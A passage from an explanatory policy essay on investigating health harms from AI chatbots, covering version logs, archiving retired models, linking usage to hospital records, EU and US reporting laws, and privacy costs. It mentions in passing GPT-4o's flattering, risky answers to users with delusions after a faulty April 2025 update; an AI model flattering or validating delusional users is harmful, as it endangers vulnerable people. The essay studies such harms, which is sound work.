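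| System instructions | Code for a stored copy of the company's standing instructions | OpenAI changed these on 27 April 2025, before it restored the earlier GPT-4o |
| Memory state | Memory on, 214 earlier messages supplied | A long history made GPT-4o's answers to delusional messages much riskier |
| Test group | Group B of test 38 | Two people using the product at the same time may have different versions |
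| Protected user code | 7KQ2… | It connects one person's entries without giving their name |

The log doesn't contain the conversation. With its six fields, the bromide patient's doctors could have identified the model version and, if it was still available, asked it his question several hundred times to learn how often it suggested bromide without a warning. They would have needed the transcript to know which answer he got. ChatGPT users can download their history if they haven't deleted it, and a version code attached to each reply would make those downloads much more useful to doctors.

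The company shouldn't be able to rewrite the log. One safeguard is to give an outside body a daily hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. If anyone changes an entry, the file no longer produces the same code. A matching code can't show that the company recorded everything correctly, so someone would also need to compare a sample of entries with the live system.

The log should last for years, because harms can take a long time to discover. Fujitsu investigated the Dalmellington bug only in 2015, five years after it first appeared. A company could delete conversations much sooner than the log.

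### Keeping retired models

A version label is much less useful if nobody can run that version any more. A company can keep a model after withdrawing it from public use. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

Researchers would need the chatbot's standing instructions, safety filters, memory software and any search tool as well as the model's weights, because its answers depend on all of them. The company would have to save these together for each release, including short-lived ones such as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. It could also save the model's answers to a few thousand standard prompts when each version goes live. If the restored version later gives noticeably different answers, something is missing from the archive. Web search will still be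 hard to reproduce, because the pages it finds will have changed.

### Linking the log to health records

A version log can't show who fell ill, and hospital records rarely show which chatbot a patient used. A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, could combine the two without giving the company anyone's diagnosis:

1. Researchers publish their plan, naming the illness, the dates and the versions they will compare.
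2. The company and the hospitals agree on a secret key that the third party never sees. Each uses it to turn a person's name, date of birth and phone number into a code. The same details always produce the same code, but the third party can't work backwards from it.
3. The company sends the codes with each person's versions and dates of use, but no conversations. The hospitals send codes with diagnoses and dates, but no names.
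4. The third party matches the codes and counts how many people in each group fell ill after using the model.
5. It releases the totals and deletes the matched file.

A new key for each study would stop anyone from combining files from different studies. The third party must also withhold the codes from the company and the hospitals, since they have the key.

Suppose a company randomly assigned a million users to each of two versions for six months, and the third party released this table:

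| | Users | Psychiatric emergencies | Per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version X | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Version Y | 1,000,000 | 2,300 | 230 |

The relative risk for Y is 1.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.08 to 1.22. Because the company assigned the versions at random, the difference in risk would be strong evidence that the version caused it, and nobody would have had to read any conversations. But the comparison couldn't show whether either version was safe, because the company has no records of non-users.

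The third party won't be able to match some users because they gave a false name or share an account. If this affects 30% of people in both groups, the relative risk is still 1.15, but with a wider interval. Comparing two companies is riskier because their match rates may differ. If their products are equally safe, but the third party can match 90% of one company's users by phone number and only 60% of the other's by email address, dividing the matched emergencies by all users would make the first product look 1.5 times as dangerous. To avoid this, the third party could first look for each user in a population register and count only the people it finds.

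Even totals can reveal information about one person. If a town's chatbot users had 41 hospital emergencies, and the total excluding people over 90 was 40, anyone who knew the town's only user over 90 would learn that this person had been in hospital. To prevent this, the third party could withhold small counts, refuse requests that overlap too closely, or add a small random number to each total. A change of up to ten either way would hardly affect a comparison between totals of 2,000 and 2,300.

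### A proposal for supervised professionals

Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes a different kind of log, for professionals who use AI in places such as hospitals, banks and law firms. Another AI model would reduce each exchange to eight fields:

- what the professional asked for
- what the AI recommended
- its reasons
- how serious a mistake would be
- how well the recommendation fits the institution's policy
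- how well the evidence supports the reasons
- whether the professional contested the answer
- what they used instead

None of these eight fields records the model's version. The system would have to record it somewhere, though, because Tempest-Walters expects institutions to receive separate figures for each model. The proposal does call for labelling each entry with the policy and evidence in force at the time, which would help an investigator tell a change in the model from a change in the rules. The sepsis researchers had to make a similar distinction between a poor model and a different definition of sepsis.

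In a small demonstration, Google's Gemini scored treatment plans that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a panel of specialists had written for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. When Gemini scored a plan twice, the policy scores matched in 84% of cases and the evidence scores in 81%. But consistent scores can still be wrong. The specialists scored no better than GPT-3.5 on evidence and slightly worse than GPT-4, partly because Gemini gave no credit for evidence missing from the guideline it was using.

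Tempest-Walters leaves the link to patient outcomes for a later stage and limits the scheme to settings with written policies, an evidence base and an accountable professional who can overrule the AI. Someone talking to ChatGPT alone has none of these. The log would also store categories instead of the original wording, which protects privacy but could remove the flattering language that investigators of delusions most need to see.

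### Who must report harm

Two parts of the EU's AI Act and three American state laws require companies to report on harm or safety. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the first four of these duties as they stood in May 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and organisations using them, to national authorities | Serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents |
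| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 |
| California's SB 243, from July 2027 | Companies offering companion chatbots, to the state's suicide prevention office | How often they referred users to crisis services, and their safety procedures |

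The AI Act counts a death or serious harm to someone's health as a serious incident. For high-risk systems, the deadline for reporting starts only when the provider has established that the AI caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. A provider that sees each case as isolated may never establish either, and investigators need the reports to discover the link. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports go to different parts of the EU system, which has no duty to combine or publish them.

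SB 53 would miss most of the harms psychiatrists have described. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A thousand separate hospital admissions to which a model contributed would probably not qualify. SB 243 covers more relevant conversations, but its count of crisis referrals is as hard to interpret as a count of incidents. It could rise simply because the chatbot has become better at suggesting help.

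### Who can obtain the records

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must record logs automatically, and companies must generally keep them for at least six months. The law also requires providers to monitor how these systems perform after release, though Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. The high-risk category includes hiring software and many medical devices, so these duties could help in cases like the sepsis alerts and job rejections. The duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for hiring software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, so investigators need to check which date applies to their case. A general chatbot that someone uses for company isn't usually a high-risk system, so the logging duty wouldn't cover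 most of the cases psychiatrists have reported.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including serious harm to mental health. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, although the law wasn't written for chatbots. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, above the 45 million threshold for a very large search engine. But Article 40 applies only after the European Commission designates a service, and a designation based on search might not cover a long conversation in which ChatGPT never searched the web.

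People who are harmed may soon have a better chance of getting evidence in court. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Once a claimant has shown enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. If this rule had applied in the Horizon case, refusing to hand over the error log would have been much riskier.

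But the directive applies only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so it won't help people harmed by GPT-4o in 2025. A claimant would also get evidence for their own case, not the records of a million other users, and a court can't order a company to produce logs it never kept.

A copyright case against OpenAI has shown that American courts can obtain chat logs on a large scale. *The New York Times* and other publishers brought the case, and in May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York told OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That requirement ended for new conversations in September. In November she ordered the company to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and another judge upheld the order in January 2026.

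Those conversations could in principle reveal a lot about how ChatGPT behaved. If one in 10,000 involved signs of psychosis, that would be 2,000 conversations. With 1,000 for each of two versions, researchers could tell whether the share of dangerous answers had risen from 20% to about 25%. But the publishers obtained the logs to look for copied articles, and researchers have no general right to use them. The sample also ends in November 2024, before the faulty GPT-4o update, and researchers cannot find out who later fell ill because users' identities are removed.

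Outside assessors now work inside some AI companies and could be well placed to check a provenance log. But when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting, the review covered the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. A study of users' health would probably need a new agreement, as well as hospital records that the companies don't have.

Parikh and colleagues think companies should have to support independent research. They point out that in drug safety and pollution research, mandatory reporting to governments gives researchers data that the companies don't control. For AI, they want compulsory data sharing, independent audits, ways to analyse data without exposing individuals, and registries of people's AI use. The adverse-event reports that others have proposed would fit into such a system if they included the log's version code.

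### Privacy, secrecy and cost

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell their families, so privacy is a serious objection to keeping more records. The minimum log reduces the risk by leaving out the conversations, but it would still reveal when someone was awake and how much they used the product. The copyright case shows that people can demand records for purposes the users never expected. A law that requires these logs should therefore limit who can use them and for what. The logs could still leak, and some users might reasonably prefer that nobody kept one.

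Asking for consent would respect that preference, but asking only after people have fallen ill could distort the results. In the example above, the true rates were 200 per 100,000 for version X and 230 for Y. If 30% of healthy users agree, but only 15% of X's ill users and 12% of Y's do, the apparent rates are about 100 and 92, so Y looks safer even though it is more harmful. Y's ill users might agree less often if they had become so attached to it that they didn't want to get it into trouble. Asking everyone when they open an account would avoid most of this problem, though people who agree may still differ from those who don't.

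Companies may also object that their standing instructions and test groups are trade secrets. An outside body could keep these confidential and publish only the results, and Coyne's visit to Fujitsu is a precedent for inspecting records on a company's own premises. A harder problem is that companies might collect less information if it could later be used against them. OpenAI's voluntary estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning have been among the most useful data, but a company that measured nothing would have attracted less criticism. Requiring every large company to make the same measurements would remove the advantage of not measuring.

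The cost of storage is a weak objection to keeping these records. If a chatbot writes 3 billion replies a day and each log entry takes up 200 bytes, a year of entries would fill about 219,000 gigabytes. Keeping them would cost about $53,000 a year at 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical cloud storage price. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would cost about $40 a month to store. Running an old model costs more because it takes engineers and suitable hardware, but investigators might need it for only a few days. Using health records could well cost more, since hospitals would have to prepare them, obtain ethical approval and pay for a secure place to match them. Smaller AI companies would find even the engineering work a burden, so a law could start with products that have tens of millions of users.
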